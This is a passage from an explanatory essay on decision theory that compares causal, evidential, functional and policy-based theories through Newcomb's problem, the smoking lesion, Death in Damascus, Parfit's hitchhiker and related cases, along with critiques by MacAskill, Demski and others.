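This is awkward to formalize, because the lesion must influence who smokes, and nothing physical can change what a fixed function outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that the lesion affects which function a person runs. People with the lesion run one that includes a liking for smoking, worth $1,000, and everyone else runs one that includes a slight dislike. The agent can't tell by introspection which function she runs.

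Suppose that she does run the smoking-lover's function, and let p be her credence that she has the lesion. The function's output makes a difference only if she has the lesion. The expected value of smoking is then p × $1,000 higher than that of not smoking, and the chance of cancer is the same either way.

Eells objected that a case in which people don't know their own desires is contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and recommend that philosophers stop using it.

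The same awkwardness arises in a case of Joyce's that Soares and Levinstein discuss. A woman has a gun aimed at a despot. For her country, killing him has a value of 10 and missing has a value of −30. A fifth of the population have a lesion that steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and all of them miss. Of the rest, 10% shoot and all of them hit. Two-thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, and the evidential formula gives shooting an expected value of about −17.

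Soares and Levinstein argue that FDT gives no answer without a description of how the lesion and the decision function share control of her finger. In their version, the lesion makes some people more likely to shoot automatically, and her decision function matters only when it is in control. In those situations the chance that she has the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she should shoot. They allow that other details can lead to other answers. A functional theorist thus needs to know more about how an agent's choice comes about than these problems usually specify.

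### Two offers of a binding commitment

Causal theorists have long held that someone who takes one box should, to be consistent, refrain from smoking too. Nozick challenged one-boxers in 1969 to find a relevant difference between the two kinds of case, and Yudkowsky proposed one. (To avoid the real link between smoking and cancer, Yudkowsky's version has people chewing gum, which a gene makes them like and which slightly protects them from a throat disease that the same gene causes.)

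A follower of CDT would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the predictor examined her, because it would cause the predictor to expect one box. She would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, even if it took effect before any cancer developed, because it would deprive her of a pleasure without improving her health. So by her own causal standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters to a decision.

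This answers the charge that nobody could consistently take one box and smoke, but it doesn't show that taking one box is right. A causal theorist can agree that the problems differ before the prediction, when a commitment can still help, and still hold that they are alike afterwards. The test also groups some Newcomb problems with the lesion problem. If the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner will decline both commitments.

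Yudkowsky devised a converse case for evidentialists, called Newcomb's Soda. A subject is equally likely to drink either of two sodas. One gives her an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the experimenters will later pay $1,000,000 to everyone who drank it. The other gives her an unconscious desire for vanilla, and those who drank it are paid nothing for it. She then chooses an ice cream, and gets $1,000 extra if she eats vanilla. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

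| Evidential value | Chocolate | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Committing before she drinks | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Choosing afterwards | $900,000 | $101,000 |

A follower of EDT would commit to vanilla beforehand but choose chocolate afterwards. A timeless reasoner, like a causal one, chooses vanilla at both times. Yudkowsky presented this case and Newcomb's problem to four friends who had not seen either before. Three took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, one of them after first saying chocolate. Four people are too few to generalize from, but their answers illustrate that someone can take one box without reasoning as an evidentialist.

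### Death in Damascus

Causal reasoning has a different problem when the agent wants to avoid the predictor. In Soares and Levinstein's version of Death in Damascus, Death has infallibly predicted whether a man will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting for him in the predicted city tomorrow. The man values his life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1.

Suppose he is 90% sure that he will stay, and so 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. On causal grounds, staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. He begins to lean towards fleeing. That makes him expect Death in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better again. On Joyce's account, he should go on revising his credences until the two options are equally attractive. If s is his credence that he will stay, this happens when

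(1 − s) × $1,000 = s × $1,000 − $1, that is, when s = 0.5005.

If he then lets a mental coin with those odds decide, he flees almost half the time, paying $1 for a journey to his death. (Causal theorists disagree about this last step. Joyce permits any act once the man's credences have settled, and Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT ultimately governs only what he should believe.)

A functional reasoner supposes that his function outputs "flee", and infers that Death will be in Aleppo and that he will die there $1 poorer. If the output is "stay", he dies in Damascus but saves the dollar, so he stays.

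In a variant that Soares and Levinstein take from Ahmed, more than a dollar is at stake. Fleeing is now free, and the man can let a truly random coin decide for him. The coin costs $1, and because Death can't predict how it will land, it raises his chance of living from zero to 50%. But if he follows CDT, he always calculates that one of the two cities offers at least an even chance of survival, worth $500 or more, while the coin is worth $500 − $1 = $499. So he declines the coin, whereas followers of FDT and EDT buy it.

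Soares and Levinstein concede that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case in which the best option is causally dominated. In this case, the man can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. Escaping Death anywhere is worth $1,000 to him. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him, so he ends up $500 ahead.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
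|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, the man would do better in either city than on the mountain, so any standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever he goes, so he gets nothing in either city and $500 on the mountain. Functional and evidential reasoners therefore both climb.

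A determined two-boxer can accept this result, as she accepts leaving Newcomb's problem with $1,000, but this result is harder to be content with. After taking both boxes, she can say she did the best she could given what was in them. The man who follows causal advice to Aleppo finds Death there and must judge, by the same standard, that he should have stayed in Damascus. Had he stayed, he would have had to judge that he should have gone to Aleppo. The case is strong evidence that causal dominance can't always settle what to do, but weaker evidence for FDT in particular, since EDT also recommends the climb.

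### Acting on a disposition without having adopted it

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that someone who follows FDT does not need to commit herself in advance, because she does what she would ideally have committed to doing, whether or not she had the chance. A causal reasoner would pay up to $979,000 for an early contract to take one box, while a functional reasoner would pay nothing for it because she would take one box anyway.

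Parfit's hitchhiker is their main example. The rescue is again worth $1,000,000 and the reward is $1,000, but this driver is right 99% of the time about whether a traveller will pay. Once home, a functional reasoner asks what her function should output for someone who has been brought home. She pays, because the expected cost of the output "pay" is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while the expected cost of "keep the money" is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

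She reaches this result without having made a resolution in the desert, whereas McClennen's resolute chooser must have made one. Meacham's cohesive theory is closer to FDT, but it connects a strategy with the world through causation or evidence, and FDT replaces both with subjunctive dependence.

The same reasoning applies when an agent has to coordinate with her future self. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen sessions. A causal reasoner skips today's session because going today wouldn't make her go next week, and she skips next week's for the same reason. A functional reasoner goes, because she sees that she will face the same decision each week and that her function will give the same output if nothing relevant has changed.

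FDT can replace a commitment only when other people's behaviour depends on an agent's decision function. Neal's predictor only sorts people into categories and may never model her reasoning, in which case a functional reasoner could take both boxes. A contract can influence even someone who has no insight into her mind, if she can show it to him.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a game of McClennen's in which one player, Row, moves first. If Row trusts the other player, Column, she can either honour his trust, which gives him 4 and her 3, or exploit it, which gives him 1 and her 4. A causal reasoner in Column's position would exploit his trust, so Row protects himself, and the best she can then get is 2. McClennen supposes that she could prevent this by paying 0.2 for a device that guarantees she will honour his trust, leaving her with 2.8. If Row can foresee what her decision function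 will output, a functional reasoner gets the full 3 without the device. If he can't, he has no more reason to trust her than to trust anyone else, and she should buy the device.

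## Causal theories that recommend taking one box

A functional reasoner has to suppose that a fixed function gives an output it can't give. Other writers have tried to justify one-boxing using only ordinary physical causes. Some treat the agent as choosing an earlier cause of both her act and the prediction. Others suppose she is unsure whether the prediction has already been made.

### The decision as a common cause

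The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing for decades, then changed his mind without giving up CDT. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, starts from the match between the act and the prediction. Neither causes the other, so something else must cause both. Eells, who developed the tickle defence, supposed that some trait of the agent influences both her decision and the predictor. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause:

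- Eells: trait → decision → act, and trait → prediction
- Spohn: decision → act, and decision → prediction

Spohn uses "decision" to mean the whole state of mind, including beliefs, desires and an intention, that leads an agent to act. The tickle defence applies in Eells's graph, so the agent should take both boxes. In Spohn's graph, deciding on one box helps cause the million to be there, with the causation running forwards in time.

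To compare her acts, the agent uses a simpler graph that leaves out her decision. A standard causal theorist would put no link between act and prediction in this graph. Spohn draws an arrow from the act to the prediction, although the prediction came first. The arrow represents the dependence due to the omitted common cause, not a causal effect of the act on the prediction. The agent then intervenes on her act, which in effect means choosing the decision behind it. The prediction changes with the act, so the usual formula favours one box.

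Spohn's theory differs from EDT because he adds the arrow only if the decision itself is the common cause. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he advises smoking. But if the desire causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. That is sensible advice about which desires to have, but someone who already has the desire is no safer if she refrains.

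Two-boxers can make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. The predictor examined an earlier state of mind, and leaving the $1,000 behind won't change that state. Spohn responds that, in his view, a rational agent was committed to one box all along, but he concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

Spohn also denies that the agent can plan to decide again at the boxes, since someone who expects to decide later hasn't decided yet. This is compatible with people sometimes deciding twice, as when a woman sincerely promises to marry a man and firmly refuses two weeks later, because Spohn's graphs represent how the agent sees her own situation. His view fits the toxin puzzle, where the donor asks for a decision by midnight. It doesn't help someone who finds herself reconsidering in front of the boxes, because her new decision comes too late to influence the prediction.

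Critics can also doubt that the decision is open to choice in the way the argument needs. Spohn requires the agent to be certain which state of mind she is in when she decides, which makes it hard for her to treat that state as one option among several. He removes the decision from the graph, along with her certainty about it, before she compares her acts. That makes the calculation possible, but a rule for deleting a node doesn't give her control over it. (Roland Poellinger's reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, also arrives at one-boxing, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.)

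### Choosing a policy that came first

The alternatives are easier to state in policy-based CDT, a theory that Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, developed independently and believes to be equivalent to Spohn's. The graph for Newcomb's problem has a node for the agent's policy, with arrows to her act and to the prediction. One value of this node is "be the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem". A follower of ordinary CDT could accept the same graph, but she would intervene on the act. Under Barnett's theory, she intervenes on the policy:

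Policy-based expected utility of an act = Σ P(outcome | do(policy that assigns the act)) × U(outcome)

With the 99% predictor, this favours one box by the same margin as the evidential and functional formulas. Like a functional reasoner, the agent lets the prediction vary with how she decides. But she avoids supposing anything logically impossible, because she imagines having a different procedure rather than the same procedure giving a different output.

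Barnett argues that an agent can choose her policy even though she already has one when she starts to deliberate. On this view, a policy is only a list of problems with an act for each, so anyone who can choose her act in each problem can choose her policy. This shows only that she can make the list true of her now, whereas the argument for one-boxing needs her to be able to choose what was true of her when the predictor looked.

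Much therefore depends on how early the policy node is placed. Barnett places it at the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is its original source code, even if somebody first wrote it on a napkin. For a human, it is some collection of neurons. Without this rule, the node could be placed as far back as the beginning of the universe, whose state already determines every later choice if determinism is true. That state doesn't implement anybody's decision procedure, and Barnett doesn't want to give the agent control over it.

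The location of the policy node can change what an agent should do. Suppose two students build agents that follow the same procedure, and the agents meet in a prisoner's dilemma. If both students copied the procedure from a professor's whiteboard, the writing on the board is the policy node for both agents, and they should cooperate. If the professor only told the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happened to pick the same one, each agent has its own policy node and should defect. An agent using functional decision theory would cooperate in both cases.

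Barnett's rule runs into difficulty if the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. The agent's genes came before any neurons that could implement a procedure, so on a strict reading her policy has no influence on the prediction and she should take both boxes. To recommend one box, Barnett would have to count the genes as part of the agent's policy. But then a lesion that makes people smoke might also count as part of their policy, in which case the theory would recommend not smoking. Barnett admits that the line between an influence on a policy and a part of it looks "worryingly arbitrary".

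### Setting aside later observations

Under Barnett's theory, an agent who chooses a policy from this early standpoint doesn't update her credences on events between the policy node and her act. She uses her observations only to find out which act her policy assigns.

In Barnett's example, a psychologist tosses a fair coin. On heads, he gives the agent $1,000,000 if he predicts that she would have paid him $5 on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the $5. Followers of CDT and EDT consider how the coin landed and keep their money. A policy-based reasoner treats the toss as still random. Paying is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50 and refusing is worth nothing, so she pays.

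Barnett sees no compelling argument for paying in this case, and defends the rule by pointing to how it helps Parfit's hitchhiker. Because the hitchhiker doesn't update on being safely home, she still counts death in the desert as something her policy could bring about. So she pays, and the driver can rely on her to do so. Causal theorists can reply, as they usually do, that this is a reason to become someone who ignores such observations, not a reason to ignore them once she is home.

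The rule doesn't make her act as if her past choices had been sensible. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to her. Last year she could have registered for a $100 discount, but she can't remember whether she did. If p is her credence that she registered, joining is worth p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50 = $100p − $50. She should join only if p is above one half, although the best plan last year was to register and then join. Barnett's theory agrees with ordinary CDT here, because whether she registered doesn't depend on the policy she is now choosing.

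### Wondering whether one is the simulation

A causal theorist can also keep evaluating acts rather than policies, but change what the agent believes about herself. If the predictor works by simulating her, she may be unable to tell whether she is the person at the boxes or the simulation. Philosophers use the term "self-locating beliefs" for beliefs about who, where or when one is. Cooper and colleagues ask how far such beliefs can make CDT's recommendations match the policy that would be best to adopt in advance.

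Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, and that even as a simulation she would want the real agent to get the money. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, a gain of $1,000,000. If she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. On causal grounds, one-boxing is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A much smaller doubt would be enough. One-boxing is ahead whenever her credence that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

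With a less accurate predictor, the right credence becomes controversial. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time, so a policy of one-boxing earns $750,000 on average and a policy of two-boxing earns $251,000. In their model, the predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box.

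"Halfers" and "thirders" disagree about how likely she is to be the simulation. Halfers hold that finding herself in front of the boxes gives her no evidence about the coin, because somebody in her position faces them however it lands. Tails therefore keeps its probability of 1/2, which she splits equally between being the real agent and being the simulation, so the simulation gets 1/4. Thirders count how many agents to expect in each position. The real agent on heads, the real agent on tails and the simulation on tails are all equally likely to exist, so the simulation gets 1/3.

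With $1,000 in the transparent box, both groups take one box. They part company if it holds $400,000.

| Advantage of one-boxing | $1,000 in the transparent box | $400,000 in the transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| As a policy, in advance | $499,000 | $100,000 |
| By causal reasoning, halfer | $249,250 | −$50,000 |
| By causal reasoning, thirder | $332,667 | $66,667 |

A causal halfer now takes both boxes, though a policy of one-boxing would earn more. A causal thirder takes one box, because the value she calculates for each option is always the value calculated in advance divided by 1.5, the expected number of agents in her position. The same choice therefore comes out best in both calculations.

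### What the theorems establish

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version of this in 1997. If everything that depends on the agent's choice is an exact copy of her, then CDT combined with thirding always permits the best advance policy. A policy is permitted if an agent who expects to follow it sees no causal reason to depart from it.

Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins that match her less exactly. If applying some rule to a fixed number of samples of her choice would reproduce the other party's behaviour, she can treat the other party as running that many simulations of her. If no fixed number is enough but the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with her policy, she can weight her credence of being the other party by how strongly that behaviour responds to small changes in her policy. In both cases, the best advance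 policy is among those that CDT permits.

Other policies may be permitted too. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea may randomise, and Theodora's chance of cooperating rises unevenly with Dorothea's. Dorothea can model Theodora as running three simulations of her for each decision and usually doing what the majority does. Her credence that she is one of the six simulations is then 6/7. The permitted policies include the best one, cooperating about 88% of the time. They also include never cooperating and the worst policy, cooperating about 36% of the time.

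This happens because the causal test detects only whether a small shift in policy would help. A policy can therefore pass even if it is worse than the policies near it, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a valley as well as at the top of a hill. In the simple Newcomb case, one-boxing is the only policy that passes. In general, though, a causal reasoner with suitable beliefs may follow the best policy but have no reason to prefer it to other policies that pass.

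The method fails altogether when a tiny change in policy can make the prediction jump. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Safe wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking 0 and poisoned wine −100, so the best policy is never to drink. But if she expects to follow that policy, she believes that the wine is safe. If she is the real agent, she would gain 1 by drinking. If she is the predictor's model of the agent, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink, whatever the predictor does. So causal reasoning favours drinking.

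Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can fix this. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, a theory on which she gives some credence to being any exact copy of herself that exists, and none to being in a situation that her policy rules out.

The results also require the real agent and her simulation to randomise independently. Suppose she can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the predictor puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If her choice always matches the simulation's, any box she buys will be empty, so the best policy is to buy nothing. Yet whatever she expects the simulation to do, one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of holding $3, so as the real agent she wants to buy that box.

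A more basic worry is where these beliefs come from. An agent can reasonably wonder whether she is a simulation if the predictor runs simulations, but a predictor that reads DNA or sorts people into categories runs none. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with anything she expects to act exactly as she does. But sometimes she has clear evidence that she is not that thing. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can see which twin she is, yet to reach the best policy she must still give some credence to being the other.

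Cooper and colleagues say explicitly that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. Someone who thinks that evidence alone should settle what to believe will object that this works backwards from the answer. That objection is strong only when there is no actual simulation.

### A program whose policy the predictor reads

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that chooses among whole policies. Reinforcement learning trains programs by rewarding them, and usually assumes the environment responds only to a program's actions, not to its policy. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for agents that may have no accurate model of their world. Where such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of possibilities and picks the policy with the best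 worst-case expected result.

In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The program chose a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy R read this policy and predicted one-boxing with probability p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R). A perfect predictor therefore predicted one-boxing exactly as often as the program did it, and one with R = 0.5 guessed at random. The expected reward works out at

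11 − 10R + p × (20R − 11).

If R is above 0.55, the last term is positive, and the program does best by always taking one box. Below 0.55 it does best by always taking both, and at exactly 0.55 every policy earns the same. In the simulations, averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program consistently chose the best policy. Aryal and colleagues report equally good results for versions of Death in Damascus and for a coordination game.

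The experiment shows that a working program can evaluate policies directly and find the best one when its rewards depend on its policy. It doesn't show that the program learned to take one box, because the researchers gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy. The program's special treatment of uncertainty, which judges each policy by its worst case, made no difference because there was only one known environment. Any program that calculated the expected reward of each policy would have made the same choice.

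Aryal and colleagues say that their program takes one box for the correct reason, whereas EDT fails to model the causal structure. But the EDT formula gives the same threshold of 0.55 for these payoffs, so this experiment can't distinguish their program from EDT. It also can't settle the dispute with two-boxers, because the predictor read a policy that the program had just selected, so the selection physically caused the prediction. A follower of CDT would also choose one-boxing at that stage, for the same reason that she would sign an early contract.

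## Whether theories of acts and theories of policies answer the same question

Causal and functional theorists can both approve of building a program that takes one box, if nobody has yet predicted what it will do. They also agree that a person benefits from becoming a one-boxer before the prediction is made. The dispute may therefore be partly verbal. Perhaps CDT and EDT are about which act is right, FDT is about which way of deciding is good to have, and the two sides disagree only because both use the word "rational".

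### Acts, rules and procedures

The philosopher William MacAskill argues for something like this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), using distinctions from moral philosophy. Any theory of what is right has to assess some kind of thing, which MacAskill calls its evaluative focal point. Philosophers most often assess acts, but they can also assess characters, motives, beliefs or sets of rules.

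A theory can assess acts directly or indirectly. For an act utilitarian, an act is right if it has the best results. Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, instead judges sets of rules by their results. He holds that an act is right if it conforms to the best set, so the right act may have worse results than some alternative.

MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, whoever checkmates first wins, but a player who relies on that standard alone will play badly. She needs rules of thumb, such as valuing rooks above bishops. A utilitarian may likewise do more good by following the rule "almost never lie" than by calculating. Someone might even do less good after becoming convinced of utilitarianism, perhaps because she starts to seem like a person who uses others.

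MacAskill finds it unclear what Yudkowsky and Soares mean to assess. They write that followers of FDT get more utility, that FDT does better on average over repeated dilemmas, and that hearing that a beloved daughter follows it would be great news. He concludes that they are mostly asking which procedure would bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime, and then judging acts by whether they conform to that procedure. He thinks that, if so, it is odd to present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT.

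| View | What it judges by results | When an act is right |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Acts | It has the best results |
| Hooker's rule consequentialism | Sets of rules | It conforms to the best set of rules |
| CDT | Acts | It has the best expected causal results |
| FDT, as MacAskill reads it | Decision procedures | It conforms to the best procedure |
| Global CDT, MacAskill's alternative | Acts, characters, procedures and anything else | It has the best expected causal results |

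This reading of FDT doesn't quite fit its formula, which ranks the possible outputs of one function in the agent's present situation. In an example of MacAskill's, people burn followers of FDT at the stake. The best procedure to have would then be a different one, but the formula still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because the burning doesn't depend on that output. Functional theorists are therefore offering advice about what to do, which conflicts with CDT's advice.

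### Global CDT

MacAskill would rather apply a single standard to everything. Under Global CDT, the right act, character, rule or procedure is the one with the best expected causal consequences. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the right act (assuming that the other player would use the money poorly). But it may be right to be the sort of person who cooperates, if others can tell what she is like or if her future opportunities depend on her record.

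MacAskill thinks global CDT also works for blackmail and for Parfit's hitchhiker. In the hitchhiker case, becoming someone who pays gets the traveller home, but once she is there she gains nothing by paying. So according to global CDT, it is rational for her to become disposed to pay but irrational to pay. MacAskill objects to calling this "rational irrationality", because the two judgments are about different things.

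Global CDT and FDT also disagree about which procedures are good to have, so Global CDT does not simply combine FDT's advice about character with CDT's advice about acts. Suppose a programmer is about to make two copies of a program, which will play the twin prisoner's dilemma, and wants both to do well. On causal grounds he should write a procedure that cooperates, because whatever he writes will go into both copies, and each will then win $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

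Now suppose the copies already exist and one of them can rewrite its own procedure before the game. Rewriting it won't affect the other copy, so by the same causal reasoning that copy should turn itself into a defector. A functional reasoner would keep the cooperative procedure, reasoning that the other copy faces the same choice and will make it the same way. So causal and functional reasoners can disagree even when both are evaluating procedures.

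### How the best procedure depends on the world

MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best decision procedure. He would want a daughter to follow different theories depending on the facts. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes for her and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT, because she would then collect everything on offer.

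Some of this variation comes from asking what a parent would hope. Hoping that a daughter is a one-boxer means wanting good news, so the question already favours evidential reasoning. If the predictor filled the boxes and has since died, teaching her to take one box wouldn't put money in them. A parent who followed Global CDT would count only what the teaching causes, and so in that case would raise a two-boxer.

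Sjölander makes the causal comparison exact by treating an agent's decision theory as something an experimenter could set. Let D be how much giving the agent EDT instead of CDT lowers the chance that the predictor expects two boxes. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, an agent who follows EDT gives up $1,000 and gains D × $1,000,000 on average. EDT therefore earns more only if D is above 0.001.

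If her theory entirely determines the prediction, D is 1, and EDT earns her $1,000,000 where CDT would have earned her $1,000. If her theory has no effect on the prediction, D is 0 and CDT earns her $1,000 more. D can be zero even if nearly all one-boxers find the million, as when the predictor relies on DNA. (A theory that randomises might do better than either.)

FDT's performance varies in a similar way. Neal argues that followers of FDT would take both boxes against a predictor who only sorts people into categories, so any complaint that causal reasoners end up poor would apply equally to followers of FDT.

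People also lack the computing power to run these theories. MacAskill says he follows rough heuristics almost all the time, and that considering every possible act and state of the world would take years. He expects the best procedure for a person or an AI system to be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on the agent's surroundings and computing resources.

Abram Demski, an AI researcher who defends a close relative of FDT, replied in comments on MacAskill's essay that a theorist can assess an algorithm's output on particular inputs rather than a whole procedure. It makes sense to ask which output would be best in Newcomb's problem even if no brain could calculate the best output for every problem. Demski adds that one-boxing should count as the right output under Global CDT too, because changing the algorithm's output would also change what a predictor running the same algorithm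 does. A causal theorist will answer that an agent causes only her own run of the algorithm, and that the predictor's run finished before she chose.

### Separate subjects

Cole Wyeth, in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, treats acts, policies and agents as separate subjects. An action theory treats the decision-maker as walled off from the rest of the world and asks which act is best. A policy theory allows for other people's knowledge of her policy, as when a husband can tell that his wife is dishonest. An agent theory is about the best thing to build, and Wyeth's sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, explains that it has to take even computing limits into account. (If a flood is coming, the best thing to build may be a boat.)

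The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez draws a similar conclusion about decision theory in general. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of his book of that name, describes why he thinks no single version can do all three of assessing choices, guiding them and explaining behaviour. For example, if utility measures how good outcomes really are, the theory can assess a novel choice but can't guide anyone, because people have access only to what they believe is good.

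Wyeth thinks these distinctions make the debate between CDT and EDT look silly. But someone standing in front of the boxes still has to choose, and Wyeth's answer for her doesn't come from the classification. Wyeth would take one box because there seems to be a 50% chance that Wyeth is the predictor's simulation, and would take both if other evidence ruled that out. This is the causal argument from self-locating belief, and it is about what to do on one occasion.

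### Demski's three stances

Demski denies that the theories are just answering different questions. In 2026 he set out three stances a decision theorist might take.

- On the advice stance, the theorist imagines a person facing a choice and asks what to tell her. The theorist needs to know only her credences, her values and her options.
- On the design stance, the theorist asks how well a decision procedure would do if someone put it into various situations.
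- On the naturalist stance, the theorist tries to understand agents as they occur in the world.

Demski thinks the advice stance leaves out part of what a decision problem is. He defines a problem as a function from decision procedures to outcomes. Given a procedure, the function consults it as often as the story requires and returns a complete course of events, which may depend partly on chance.

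A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows how this works. The small box always holds $1,000, and the predictor is perfect.

1. The predictor works out what the procedure would do on seeing $1,000,000 in the large box.
2. If it would leave the small box behind, the predictor fills the large one. Otherwise the large box stays empty.
3. The agent sees the real boxes and makes her choice.

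An agent whose procedure is to take both boxes on seeing them full ends up with $1,000, while one whose procedure is to leave the small box ends up with $1,000,000. The predictor works out what the first agent would do on seeing the large box full, and so leaves it empty. An adviser who starts from the point where the agent sees a full box ignores this earlier prediction, so taking both boxes looks clearly better.

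### Calibration

The definition also gives Demski a reason to set some standard examples aside. Roughly, a problem is calibrated for a procedure if the credences the problem gives the agent match what happens when agents using that procedure face the problem. Demski argues that the smoking lesion isn't calibrated for CDT.

Everyone who follows CDT smokes in this case, with or without the lesion, so among them smoking is not evidence of cancer. A causal reasoner who knows this can't believe both that the statistics linking smoking with cancer are right and that they apply to her. Demski thinks it is unfair to misinform an agent and then blame her decision procedure for what she does.

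Lewis demands that a theory also work for people with imperfect self-knowledge. Demski answers that a designer doesn't introduce flaws on purpose. Demski also thinks that people who can't introspect reliably can still learn about themselves by watching what they do.

There are two ways to make calibration precise, and they favour different theories. The looser one requires the agent's credences to match the real frequencies, given what she observes, but allows the predictor to consult her procedure about situations that never occur. Demski argues that updateless decision theory (UDT) then gives the best results. On this theory, proposed by Wei Dai, an agent picks the policy that is best by her prior credences and keeps to it after new observations.

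The stricter requirement is that an agent's credences be accurate even when the predictor is only imagining her. An imagined agent who seems to see a full box must know that the box may not be real. Agents who update on what they see can then do well too, like the causal reasoner who suspects she is a simulation. Demski prefers the looser requirement because it seems to cover more problems, but he allows that the two may be equally general.

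MacAskill had already objected to judging choices by prior credences. Suppose someone thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. Her prior credences favor avocado, but she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied that a policy can respond to information. If she was initially 70% confident that she preferred avocado, always choosing avocado gives her a 70% chance of getting the sandwich she prefers, while choosing whichever she prefers after tasting both guarantees it. Following the best policy conflicts with ordinary updating only in special cases, such as the transparent boxes, where how she would respond to an observation affects what happens in situations where she doesn't make that observation.

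Demski admits that UDT, unlike CDT and EDT, needs the agent's prior, which the description of her present choice doesn't supply. It isn't clear what a real agent's prior is, or which mathematical truths it should already include.

A two-boxer can accept most of this as an account of how to design agents. Demski's argument for UDT assumes that we should judge a procedure by its average performance. A causal theorist can agree but deny that we should judge an act that way. Demski needs a different argument to show that the two judgements shouldn't differ.

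### Whether an agent should work against herself

Demski draws on the naturalist stance. The parts of an animal generally serve common purposes: a shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and its heart pumps blood to the muscles that move it. Demski thinks that an agent's decisions are related in a similar way, and that good advice shouldn't make them conflict. Global CDT does this when it recommends a character and then condemns the acts that the character produces.

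One test he considers is whether some other procedure would be better from the standpoint of every decision the agent makes. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. The test counts against the causal reasoner who skips the gym every week. Each week she would rather be someone who always goes than someone who never does, but her weekly choices together make her someone who never goes.

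The test doesn't help with Parfit's hitchhiker. The traveller is better off in the desert as someone who pays, but once she has been rescued and is home, she is $1,000 better off as someone who doesn't. Neither procedure is better from both standpoints, so a causal theorist can pass the test and still keep the money.

Demski says the idea of shared purpose isn't fully worked out, and may permit an agent either to keep to the policy she would have chosen in advance or to depart from it. Her decisions might share a purpose that she is still uncertain about. If she cares about what happens in the real world, and is still learning which world that is, she may reasonably refuse to pay for a benefit she would have received only if a coin had landed the other way. The appeal to shared purpose makes conflict within an agent look like a defect, but it doesn't show that she must always keep to the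 policy she would have chosen in advance.

### Commitment theory

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Schmied suggests ending the dispute by letting causal theorists keep the word "rational". Advocates of FDT could call their subject commitment theory instead of decision theory. Decision theory would then be about which choices are rational, and commitment theory about how people should force their future selves to be irrational.

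Schmied's first example is a near-perfect predictor who threatens to publish an embarrassing secret of yours unless you pay $100. Making the threat is slightly bad for him, so he does it only if he expects you to pay. If you can commit yourself beforehand to not paying, you should, because he then won't threaten you. Schmied generalizes this by proposing that you commit yourself now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this "the great commitment" and thinks it is good by definition.

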